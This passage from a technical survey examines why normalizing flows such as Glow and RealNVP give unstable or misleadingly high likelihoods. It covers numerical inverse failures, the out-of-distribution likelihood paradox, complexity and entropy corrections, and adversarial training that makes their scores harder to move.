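If this ratio is far above the ratio for random noise and close to the largest singular value at the clean image, the attack moved the image along a thin direction that already existed there. If it exceeds the largest singular value, the map is steeper somewhere between the clean image and the attacked one. No one appears to have published a measurement of this kind for an attack on Glow or RealNVP. The link between thin directions and large losses is proved for linear flows but only inferred for these models.

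### How coupling layers compound

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. In a chain of layers, the constants multiply. Ten layers that can each double a distance can together magnify it 1,024 times, and this applies to an attacker's change as well as to a rounding error. Xu and Campbell (2023), in *Embracing the chaos*, write out the bound for rounding errors. If each of $N$ layers adds an error of at most $\tau$, the final error is at most

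$$\tau \sum_{n=1}^{N} \prod_{j=n+1}^{N} \mathrm{Lip}(F_j),$$

where $F_j$ is layer $j$. An error made early passes through the most layers and can grow the most.

Behrmann and colleagues prove a theorem about how the two kinds of coupling layer differ here. The theorem assumes that both layers use the same shift network $t$, and that the networks are smooth and non-constant, with finite Lipschitz constants.

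- An additive layer, which only shifts values, has a bound that holds for all inputs. Its Lipschitz constant is at most $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(t)$ in both directions.
- An affine layer, which also scales them, has no such global bound in either direction. It has bounds only for inputs within a limited range, and these are strictly larger than the additive layer's.

The difference comes from the derivative of the changed values with respect to the copied ones. For the exponential version of the layer, it is

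$$\frac{\partial y_b}{\partial x_a} = \mathrm{diag}\!\left(x_b \odot e^{s(x_a)}\right) J_s + J_t,$$

where $J_s$ and $J_t$ are the Jacobians of the scale and shift networks. The input $x_b$ appears as a factor, so the derivative can grow without limit as $x_b$ grows. In an additive layer only $J_t$ remains.

A global bound can be large. For thirty-two additive layers with $\mathrm{Lip}(t) = 1$, it allows a change to be magnified by up to $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. Behrmann and colleagues use the bounds to compare designs and warn that they are usually too loose to predict what a trained network will do.

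Consecutive layers with exponential scales can make a loss grow much faster than the square of the budget. Suppose two layers with the simplest possible scale networks act on an input $(a, b)$. The first replaces $b$ with $b\,e^{a}$, and the second replaces $a$ with $a\,e^{b}$, using the new $b$. The final $a$ is about 15 for the input $(1, 1)$ and about 1,250 for $(1.5, 1.5)$, because the two ordinary layers together produce an exponential of an exponential. The outputs of trained networks grow more slowly than this, particularly if the networks scale by a sigmoid.

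A tester can look for compounding by running the clean and attacked images through the flow and recording the distance between them after every layer. Hong and colleagues similarly tracked the variance of the values after each layer in a small conditional flow, which generates outputs to match a second input, the condition. The variance stayed moderate throughout with a normal condition. With an abnormal one, it was similar until the fourth affine coupling layer, where it grew more than 10,000-fold. The experiment supports this method of diagnosis, but it doesn't show that attacked scores collapse in this way, because the flow was running from noise to output and wasn't under attack.

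### Why training steadies the map only near its data

The training loss partly restrains the map. Behrmann and colleagues note that the logarithm is steepest near zero, so the volume term penalizes very small singular values much more than it rewards very large ones. The latent term penalizes latent points far from the centre, which discourages excessive stretching.

This effect can be strong. Behrmann and colleagues trained invertible networks with affine coupling layers to classify CIFAR-10 images. Without the flow loss, the smallest singular value was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$ and the largest was 1,700. Adding the flow loss with a weight of only $10^{-5}$ raised the smallest to 0.035 and lowered the largest to 77.

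However, training evaluates this loss only at the training images with dequantization noise added. In another experiment, Behrmann and colleagues trained flows on a two-dimensional checkerboard that filled a square from −4 to 4. Their affine models became unstable outside the square, and the standard one returned "not a number" for the density at some points. They had made the models large to bring out such failures.

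Training covers only a small cube of noise around each image, and an attack with a budget of 8 moves the image well outside it. In 3,072 dimensions, few other training images are likely to be close enough to keep the flow's map stable there. This would explain why a model can score clean images well but fail on images a few grey levels away, though no one seems to have tested the explanation on attacked images.

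### Exploding inverses and the round-trip check

A flow is invertible in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every intermediate result. If the map from image to noise shrinks a direction almost to nothing, rounding erases the differences along it. The inverse then magnifies what is left, including the rounding error. Behrmann and colleagues call this an exploding inverse.

A layer that multiplies a value by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789 can lose information to rounding. After eight such layers, two inputs that started 1 apart are only $10^{-8}$ apart. Near these values, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the computer may store both results as the same number. No inverse can then recover both inputs.

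The round-trip check looks for this failure directly:

1. Add one fixed draw of dequantization noise to the image, and convert the pixel values to the range that the model saw in training.
2. Map the image to latent space and keep every latent value, including those that leave a multi-scale flow early.
3. Map the latent point back and measure the difference from the starting image.
4. Count infinite and "not a number" results separately, since they would ruin an average.
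5. Compare the errors with those of clean validation images.

Behrmann and colleagues ran this kind of check on publicly available Glow and Residual Flow models trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images from each out-of-distribution source. One source was Rademacher noise, which sets each value at random to one of two extremes.

| Images | Glow, infinite error | Glow, mean error of the rest | Residual Flow, infinite error | Residual Flow, mean error |
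|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0% | 0.029 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.000055 | 0% | 0.073 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0% | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | – | 0% | 0.0072 |
| Rademacher noise | 100% | – | 0% | 0.0019 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0% | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0% | 0.029 |
| tinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.035 |

Even among the textures that Glow reconstructed with finite error, the mean error was more than a thousand times that of CIFAR-10 images. The Residual Flow never produced an infinite error, although its errors on ordinary images were larger than Glow's. It inverts by repeated approximation, so small errors may only mean that it stopped too early.

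SVHN is the exception for Glow, with errors as small as those on CIFAR-10, so numerical failure probably doesn't explain the high scores that Glow models give to SVHN images. Uniform noise is a greater concern because the attack that Pope and colleagues used to raise scores started from a uniform noise image. They attacked a different copy of Glow, which may not have failed in the same way, but a tester who starts from noise should run the round trip before trusting any score.

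These failures do not show up in the ordinary training figures. When Behrmann and colleagues trained their own flows on CIFAR-10, an affine model that failed on its own generated samples reached 3.51 bits per dimension on test images, slightly better than the 3.55 of an additive model that stayed stable.

A flow can also fail on inputs that look normal. Hong and colleagues studied conditional flows that sharpen or brighten photographs, and cite an earlier report of severe artifacts in more than 2% of one model's test images. They trace the artifacts to exploding inverses. The faulty results came mostly from photographs that looked like the rest to a person, but whose internal encodings were far, in Mahalanobis distance, from those of the training photographs.

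### Searching within the dequantization noise

Behrmann and colleagues then searched for failures within the training distribution. They started from a training image and used 200 steps of PGD to maximize the round-trip error of flows trained on CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels. They limited the perturbation to the image's dequantization noise, so every point the search could reach was a valid training sample.

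These images had 32 levels per colour value instead of the usual 256. The permitted change of half a level therefore equals four levels on the 256-level scale, which is within the range of common attack budgets.

The search drove the round-trip error to "not a number" for both a standard affine model and one whose scale factors could not fall below 0.5. The altered image looked the same as the original. The Residual Flow stayed stable, but the attack on it was weaker because memory limited the search to five steps of the model's approximate inverse.

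This is the closest published experiment to an attack on the score, but it maximized the reconstruction error rather than the loss of likelihood. It shows that numerical failures exist within a few grey levels of real images. It does not show whether PGD on the score runs into them, and Pope and colleagues report no round-trip errors that could settle this.

### Telling real sensitivity from numerical failure

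Behrmann and colleagues conclude that a flow's likelihood is not meaningful where mapping an input to the latent space and back fails to recover it. If so, some extreme scores are not densities.

Xu and Campbell give a reason for caution about that conclusion. They studied flows that approximate known probability distributions by applying the same map hundreds of times. In two toy examples, the computed path drifted from the exact one by as much as the width of the whole distribution in fewer than 100 steps. But the computed log-densities were still within about 0.1% to 1% of the exact values, which they obtained with 2,048-bit arithmetic.

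Their explanation is a property called shadowing. The numerical path strays from the exact path of the intended input, but it often stays close to the exact path of some other input very near it. If that distance is at most $w$ at every step, the error in the log-density is at most

$$w\left(L_p + L_Z + \sum_{n} L_n\right).$$

Here $L_p$ is the steepest slope of the model's log-density near the input, $L_Z$ is the steepest slope of the Gaussian's log-density near the computed latent point, and $L_n$ is the steepest slope of layer $n$'s log-determinant.

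Attacked images are a bad case for this bound because PGD moves them towards places where the score is steep. Xu and Campbell also used 64-bit arithmetic and tested no image models. Image flows usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds hundreds of millions of times more coarsely. Their result means that a failed round trip doesn't prove a score wrong, but we can't use that result to conclude that an attacked score is right.

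The tester needs both the round trip, which tests the map, and the 64-bit rescoring from the lowering test, which tests the score. The noise has to stay the same for this comparison.

| 64-bit score | Round trip | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Succeeds | The model is sensitive here, and the singular values and layer distances can show why |
| Agrees | Fails | The formula gives a stable number, but the map loses information, so the result belongs in a separate category |
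| Disagrees | Succeeds or fails | Rounding has distorted the score, and the number is not a usable density |

A round trip that starts from an image can also miss extreme stretching, because the inverse then shrinks the errors. Decoding a latent point and encoding the result catches this case. This direction may reveal more about Glow's score of 2.0 million, which probably comes from huge latent values.

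The right fix for an unstable score depends on its cause. More precise arithmetic can remove instability caused by rounding, but it won't make a steep score less steep, which requires a different model.

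## Finding out why out-of-distribution inputs score high without an attack

Some unfamiliar datasets score higher than the training data without any attack, and the reason matters to attackers too. Whatever raises the scores of house-number images under a model trained on images of animals and vehicles suggests simple edits that would raise the scores of other inputs.

### Unfamiliar images that beat the training data

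Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They scored SVHN house numbers with the first model and MNIST handwritten digits with the second. They also scored images whose pixels all had the same value and images of random pixels. All results are in bits per dimension, so a lower number means a more likely image.

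| Glow trained on | Own training images | Own test images | Unfamiliar dataset | Constant image | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

SVHN images score about 3,300 bits higher on average than CIFAR-10's test images. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images don't explain the gap. On the same pair of datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues measured an AUROC of 5.5% for Glow and 6.0% for RealNVP, which means a randomly chosen SVHN image scores higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image about 94% of the time.

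The effect occurs in only one direction. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 99.1% for Glow and 98.4% for RealNVP. Someone who tested only in that direction would conclude that likelihood detects out-of-distribution inputs almost perfectly.

Nalisnick and colleagues also found the effect in PixelCNN and in variational autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's complexity strongly affects diffusion models' likelihoods too. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports high likelihoods for out-of-distribution speech in continuous flows built for speech synthesis.

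### Ruling out the volume term and bad luck in training

Nalisnick and colleagues first split the score into its latent and volume terms. SVHN's latent terms were slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, as they should be for unfamiliar images, but its volume terms were clearly higher, which made its total score higher too. The volume term therefore seemed the most likely cause of the high scores.

To test whether the volume term explains the high scores, researchers trained a constant-volume Glow. Its coupling layers only shift values, and its channel-mixing matrices stretch volume by the same factor for every image, so the volume term can't favour one image over another. SVHN still scored above the CIFAR-10 training images, even though its advantage in ordinary Glow comes from the volume term.

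Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different random starting weights hardly changed the gap. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because SVHN scored higher than CIFAR-10 throughout the run.

### Why a smaller variance can mean a higher score

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result for constant-volume flows with a second-order approximation. Let $P$ be the source of the training data and $Q$ the unfamiliar source, and suppose that both have the same mean $x_0$. Near that mean,

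$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top(x-x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top H (x-x_0),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the log-density at $x_0$ and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over either source removes the linear term, since deviations from the mean average zero. The quadratic term becomes half the trace of $H$ times the covariance, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[H(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\big].$$

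In a constant-volume flow, only the latent term contributes to $H$. Nalisnick and colleagues treat the map as multiplying every value in colour channel $c$ by one factor $\alpha_c$, which they compute from the channel-mixing matrices. With a standard Gaussian as the noise, the difference is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \alpha_c^2\,(V_{Q,c} - V_{P,c}),$$

where $V_c$ adds up the variances of the 1,024 pixels in channel $c$, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The sums are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Putting them in gives

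$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right),$$

which can't be negative, whatever the model has learned. That would explain why neither the ensemble nor the length of training made a difference. Exchanging the two datasets reverses the sign, which matches the one-sided results. The formula also fits a Glow model trained on ImageNet, whose images vary the most of the datasets compared: SVHN and both CIFAR datasets scored above ImageNet's own test images.

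The derivation rests on several simplifications:

- It expands the log-density around a single point, although most images lie far from the mean image.
- It assumes equal means, while the means of SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ by up to nearly 38 grey levels at some pixels.
- It treats the shifts in the coupling layers as if they left all derivatives alone, although a real shift network mixes pixels in a nonlinear way.
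- It assumes diagonal covariances, which means that neighbouring pixels vary independently.
- It doesn't cover affine coupling layers, so it says nothing definite about the Glow and RealNVP models that people normally use.

The diagonal covariances are the most serious problem. In a linear flow with equal means, the second-order formula is exact and weights each direction in proportion to $1/\lambda_i$, the inverse of the training variance along it. For example, an unfamiliar source with variances 0.5 and 0.03 has only about half the total variance of the earlier Gaussian, whose variances are 1 and 0.01, yet it scores 0.75 nats lower on average because it varies more along the thin axis. In photographs, the thin directions are mostly differences between neighbouring pixels, which a calculation that treats pixels as independent leaves out.

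### Graying as an attack without gradients

If a smaller variance raises the score, an attacker can shrink it by hand. Graying moves every pixel value towards the middle of its range:

$$x' = 128 + (1-c)(x-128).$$

Nalisnick and colleagues found that graying raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. An attacker can therefore use graying to raise an image's likelihood without a gradient, a copy of the model, or any knowledge of its training data beyond a rough idea of the mean.

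A linear flow whose mean is mid-grey gives an estimate of how much graying raises the score. Graying multiplies the latent point by $1-c$, which removes a share $1-(1-c)^2$ of the latent penalty. With $c = 1/16$, no value moves by more than 8 grey levels, and the score of a typical input with 3,072 values rises by about 186 nats, or 0.09 bits per dimension. Halving the contrast raises it by 0.54 bits per dimension and usually leaves the content recognizable. The gain is proportional to the latent penalty, so inputs further from the mean in Mahalanobis distance gain more. The gradient-based attacks raise the score far more within a budget of 8 grey levels, but an attacker who can change the contrast freely may not need them.

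### How coupling layers earn likelihood on any image

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the coupling layers. A layer copies $x_a$ and uses it to shift and scale $x_b$. With a suitable choice of shift, the changed part of the output is

$$y_b = \big(x_b - \hat{x}_b(x_a)\big) \odot \exp(s(x_a)),$$

where $\hat{x}_b$ is a prediction of the pixels in $x_b$. As with any thin direction, the best scale is the inverse of the spread, here the standard deviation $r$ of the prediction errors. The layer can therefore afford a large scale only where it predicts well, and halving $r$ gains one bit for every changed value.

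RealNVP's checkerboard mask makes this prediction easy because every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The channel masks have the same effect, because an earlier step puts differently sampled copies of the image into separate channels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a two-layer RealNVP on FashionMNIST and found that it also predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well. The predicted scales were largest in backgrounds and other large patches of one colour.

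This explains the split that Nalisnick and colleagues observed. Images of house numbers have more flat areas than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the layers produce larger scales and the volume term rises. A constant-volume flow can't adjust its scales, but smaller prediction errors still bring the latent point closer to the centre.

Information can also pass from one layer to the next. To show this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the checkerboard with horizontal masks. The first layer changed the bottom half of the image using the top half, the second changed the top using the bottom, and the third changed the bottom again. A network trained on clothing cannot predict the top of a handwritten digit from its bottom. The first layer predicted badly, but the later two reconstructed the digit almost perfectly. They attribute this to the first layer encoding the top half in the bottom half, where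 the second layer can decode it. They call this co-adaptation and suspect that it also happens under the standard masks, though they have not shown this directly.

Neither mechanism depends on what the picture shows. The latent images confirm this, because the outlines of the original picture are visible in them when they are averaged over 40 draws of dequantization noise.

A short proof by Kirichenko and colleagues shows that training doesn't penalize such generic solutions. They start with any bounded density and draw balls around the training images, small enough to contain at most half of the total probability. They keep the density inside the balls and move all the remaining probability into equally tiny regions around any other images. The training likelihood stays the same, but the density at the other images can be made arbitrarily high. Which unfamiliar images score high therefore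 depends on the architecture and training procedure as well as the data.

### What changed when the flow could no longer copy its neighbours

If pixel prediction causes the high scores, making it harder should lower them for unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this in several ways.

Adding a bottleneck of only $l$ values to each network that predicts the shifts and scales worked well on FashionMNIST. Without the bottleneck, MNIST scored higher than FashionMNIST. With $l = 100$ the order reversed, and with 50 or 10 the two sets of scores overlapped less, while FashionMNIST's scores stayed about the same. For a flow trained on CelebA's faces, the bottleneck narrowed the gap, but SVHN still scored slightly higher than CelebA.

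Changing the masks gave similar results. The horizontal mask stops the flow from predicting pixels from their immediate neighbours but still allows co-adaptation, and out-of-distribution images still scored higher on average. The cycle mask divides the image into quadrants, and information must pass through several layers before it can return to the quadrant it came from. With this mask, FashionMNIST scored above MNIST on average, and CelebA came close to SVHN but did not exceed it. These results support the proposed mechanisms, although changing the masks doesn't completely fix the problem.

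Training on high-level features made a larger difference. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to its 1,792 output features. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 6% to 73%, and every other pairing of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN exceeded 99.9%. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so lower dimension alone can't explain the improvement.

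A flow can also separate two datasets if it is trained directly to do so. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to maximize the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and minimize that of CelebA, the two became easy to tell apart. SVHN, which was not used in training, still scored about as high as CIFAR-10.

### Image complexity and a corrected score

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, looked for the cause in the images rather than the network. They scored twelve datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The model assigned the highest likelihoods to images of a single colour, followed by handwritten characters, digits and clothing on plain backgrounds. It assigned the lowest to random noise.

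They then measured each image's complexity by its losslessly compressed size. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.94, depending on the compressor. Compressed size alone separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN about as badly as the flow did. Its AUROC was 7.7%, compared with 8.3% for the flow.

In a further experiment, they averaged noise images over blocks of increasing size, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. They attribute this to falling complexity, but averaging also reduces the variance by pulling pixel values toward mid-grey. Averaging over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels reduces the standard deviation of uniform noise from about 74 grey levels to 9, which could account for part of the rise.

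Their single-colour images make a better test. They drew each colour at random, so the variances of the pixels in one channel add up to about 85 on the scale used above. CIFAR-10's add up to only 59 to 68, and its mean is nearly the same. The formula for independent pixels therefore predicts that the single-colour images score lower than CIFAR-10, but they scored higher than any other dataset. Neighbouring pixels in a single-colour image never differ, so both the complexity and the pixel-prediction accounts predict a high score.

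Serrà and colleagues use compressed size to correct the score:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension. A higher $S$ means a more suspicious input. Suppose the flow assigns 3.5 bits per dimension to a photograph that the compressor stores in 5, and 2.4 to a house number that the compressor stores in 3. The photograph gets $-1.5$ and the house number $-0.6$, so the house number now looks more suspicious.

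The correction is a likelihood ratio. A compressor that stores an image in $n$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-n}$, so it acts as a general-purpose model of images. $S$ measures how much more probability the compressor gives the image than the flow does. Simplicity raises an image's probability under both models, so its effect cancels in the ratio.

On Glow, the correction with the FLIF compressor raised the AUROC for SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0%. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those in CIFAR-10, with the AUROC rising from 58.2% to 73.6%. Part of that 73.6% may arise because the normal data in this comparison were the same CIFAR-10 images used to train the flow. CIFAR-10's test images, which should also count as normal and give an AUROC of about 50%, reached 61.8%.

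The choice of compressor matters a lot. With PNG, the AUROC for SVHN was only 78.7%. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST was 99.7% with FLIF and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

The correction can also spoil a detector that already works. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, applied it with PNG to a Glow model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC fell from 99.2% to 52.7%. For a Residual Flow trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, it fell from 97.9% to 34.1%. Tests should therefore include out-of-distribution datasets that are simpler than the training data and some that are more complex.

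### The entropy account and its remedy

Kim and Yoon build on a decomposition that they credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For any model $p$, the average score of a source $Q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] = -\mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p).$$

The entropy $\mathbb{H}(Q)$ is low when the source concentrates on few possibilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$ is zero when the model matches the source and grows with the mismatch. Subtracting the same expression for the training source gives

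$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = \mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathbb{H}(P) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p).$$

An unfamiliar source scores higher on average than the training data if its entropy is lower by a larger amount than its divergence from the model is higher. This can happen even when the model fits its training data perfectly.

The equation is exact, but entropy alone doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose the model is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and the unfamiliar data follow a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. The entropy difference gives the unfamiliar data an advantage of 2.30 nats, and the divergence subtracts 1.81, leaving about 0.5. Narrowing the unfamiliar source further increases the entropy difference without limit, but the advantage never exceeds 0.5 nats. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that their theory doesn't control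 the divergence from the unfamiliar source.

In their first experiment, they added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC was close to 100% once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels. They attributed this to higher entropy. However, they added no noise to the normal images, and the noise baselines for the lowering attack showed that noise lowers those images' scores too.

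A real detector doesn't know which inputs are unfamiliar. Kim and Yoon's remedy, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), estimates this from a pretrained image classifier:

1. Compute the classifier's features for the training images and store them.
2. Compute the same features for the new image, and find its highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ to any stored image.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\alpha(1-\lambda)$ to the new image, so that less familiar images get more noise.
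4. Score the noisy image with the flow, and flag it if the score is low.

For a Residual Flow trained on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised the AUROC for SVHN from 2.6% to 99.2%. But the similarity $\lambda$ alone, without any flow, reached 99.5%, and a variant that gives the flow only the noise reached 99.4%. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy affects the likelihood more than content does. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the classifier detects the out-of-distribution inputs and the flow only measures how much noise the method has added.

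To test whether the flow contributes anything, they replaced $\lambda$ with random values that separated the datasets with an AUROC of only 76%. SPEM then reached 78% to 82%, so the flow did add information. But the model in this test was trained on SVHN, and its plain likelihood already exceeds 99% on the same pairs. SPEM with a weak similarity measure therefore did much worse than the likelihood alone.

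Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) give a similar, older account in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They argue that normal inputs belong to a model's typical set, which need not overlap with its regions of highest density. For example, nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell away from its peak. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, adds that unfamiliar data can score higher if they lie closer to the peak along low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood.

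This suggests a two-sided test, and Serrà and colleagues tried a simple one on Glow. The test reached 84.5% on SVHN but only 45.8% on CelebA, whose typical scores are too similar to CIFAR-10's.

### Why the effect is rare in tables

Tabular data seems much less prone to this problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tested two physics datasets, with 15 and 50 features, and the normal class scored higher on average in every case, with AUROCs between 71% and 88%. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, extended the test to all 47 tabular datasets in the ADBench collection. They compared the likelihood from NICE, an early coupling-layer flow, with 13 other detectors.

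The flow had the highest average AUROC, 85.8%, against 83.6% for the next best method. It fell below 50% on only one dataset, yeast, where it reached 46.5% and most of the other detectors also did worse than chance. (They chose each method's settings by its average result on these same datasets, so all of the figures may be somewhat optimistic.)

Kim and colleagues count a failure as counterintuitive only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and even the smallest of their winning margins is large. None of the 47 datasets meets both conditions. This definition is lenient toward the flow, because a single detector that barely beats it is enough to rule out a counterintuitive failure. The count of AUROCs below 50% is easier to interpret and supports the same conclusion.

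One reason is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every dimension makes the unfamiliar data score slightly higher on average, the total gap grows in proportion to $D$, while the spread of the scores grows only with $\sqrt{D}$. For example, if the model is a standard Gaussian and the unfamiliar data has a variance of 0.8 in every direction, the unfamiliar data scores 0.1 nats higher per dimension on average. The AUROC is then about 37% with 10 dimensions and practically zero with 3,072.

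Kim and colleagues tested this by reducing images to fewer components. For a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC rose from 8.4% with 1,024 components to 34.9% with 30. For one trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-100, it fell from 99.3% to 86.2%. Both results moved closer to the 50% expected by chance, but the model trained on CIFAR-100 still tended to give SVHN images higher scores.

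The other reason Kim and colleagues give is correlation between features. They estimated that the CIFAR-10 data really vary in only 11 directions, or 0.4% of their 3,072 dimensions, while the estimates for four tabular datasets were between 39% and 81%. When a table has few redundant features, the flow can predict less of each feature from its neighbours and has fewer directions of low variation to stretch. Kim and colleagues leave aside genomic data, which are an exception because they can have tens of thousands of closely related features. The reassuring result may not apply to data of that kind.

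We also can't infer much about attacks from how rare the effect is. A table with two nearly redundant features still has a direction in which the data vary little, and an attacker can raise the score by making the two features agree.

### Where each explanation tells an attacker to push

The explanations overlap more than their names suggest. An image that a coupling layer predicts well from neighbouring pixels usually compresses well, and it deviates little along the thin directions of a Gaussian fitted to photographs. A dataset of such images also tends to have low entropy. All of the accounts therefore expect smoothing to raise the score, as it did in the attacks on diffusion models. They differ on other edits:

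| Explanation | Edit it recommends | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller variance | Reduce the contrast | Flat images in random colours vary a lot but score very high |
| Pixel prediction | Remove fine texture and keep large areas of even colour | Co-adaptation may help the flow with patterns that neighbours alone don't predict |
| Image complexity | Make the file compress better | A repeated pattern compresses well even if neighbouring pixels differ sharply |
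| Entropy | Remove noise, and imitate a source with little variety | Entropy describes a whole source, so it can't rank two edits of one image |

Scoring a fine black-and-white checkerboard, which takes a single pass through the model, would distinguish between two of these explanations. The image compresses to almost nothing, so under the complexity explanation it should score high. But each pixel is the opposite of its nearest neighbours, so a flow that has learned to predict pixels from their neighbours in photographs should give it a low score.

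Pixel prediction is the most useful guide for real inputs, because it allows strong contrast between large regions. An attacker can keep an object's outline and smooth everything inside it. A tester can compare this edit with graying at the same budget, recording the latent and volume terms for each. If smoothing raises the likelihood mainly through the volume term, the coupling layers are producing larger scales in flat areas.

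The remedies change what an attacker must achieve. Against the compression-corrected score, an attacker needs images that have high likelihood under the flow but don't compress well. The near-sample attack of Arvinte and colleagues came close to producing such images for a diffusion model. Against SPEM, the attacker would try to make the classifier's features resemble those of a training image. SPEM would then add almost no noise, so a smooth image would keep its high score. Flows trained on features, such as the factory-defect detectors CFlow and FastFlow, could be attacked the same way.

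## Training and designing flows whose scores are harder to move

The most direct way to make a flow's scores harder to move is to train it on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues introduced this kind of adversarial training for classifiers, and Pope and colleagues adapted it to flows by using the negative log-likelihood as the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_\theta(x+\delta)\Big],$$

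where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. At every training step, PGD lowers the scores of a batch of images under the current weights, and the update then changes the weights to raise the scores of those attacked images. Hybrid training does the same but fills half of each batch with clean images. With ten attack steps, an update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, or about six in hybrid training.

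### What the hardened Glow models scored

Pope and colleagues trained Glow on clean images, on attacked images, and on an equal mixture of the two. They generated the training attacks with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8. The test attacks used 32 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on LSUN bedrooms. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension.

| Budget | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, hybrid | CIFAR-10, adversarial | LSUN, clean training | LSUN, hybrid | LSUN, adversarial |
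|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 5.9 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 35.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 32 | – | – | – | 36.4 | 8.1 | 7.7 |

Adversarial training and hybrid training both prevent the collapse in scores, even when the attack budget is four times the one used in training. Adversarial training worsens the scores of clean CIFAR-10 images by 1.3 bits per dimension, or about 4,000 bits per image. Hybrid training worsens them by only 0.2 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, but by 0.5 on LSUN.

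Pope and colleagues report only attacks that lower the likelihood scores of their hardened Glow models, and they report no hardened version of RealNVP. They tested with a longer run of the attack method used in training, and the stronger auto-weighted PGD didn't exist yet.

They describe hybrid training as "achieving the best of both worlds". That is fair for the average scores, but an alarm depends on how far an attack moves images from the model's own clean scores. At a budget of one grey level, the average worsens by 1.1 bits per dimension for the hybrid model and by only 0.2 for the adversarially trained model. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.45 bits per dimension under both models, the figure assumed earlier for ordinary Glow, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images would lie near 4.65 for the hybrid model and 5.75 for the adversarially trained one. The average image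 would cross the hybrid model's threshold at a budget of 1, but would reach the adversarially trained model's threshold only at a budget of about 8.

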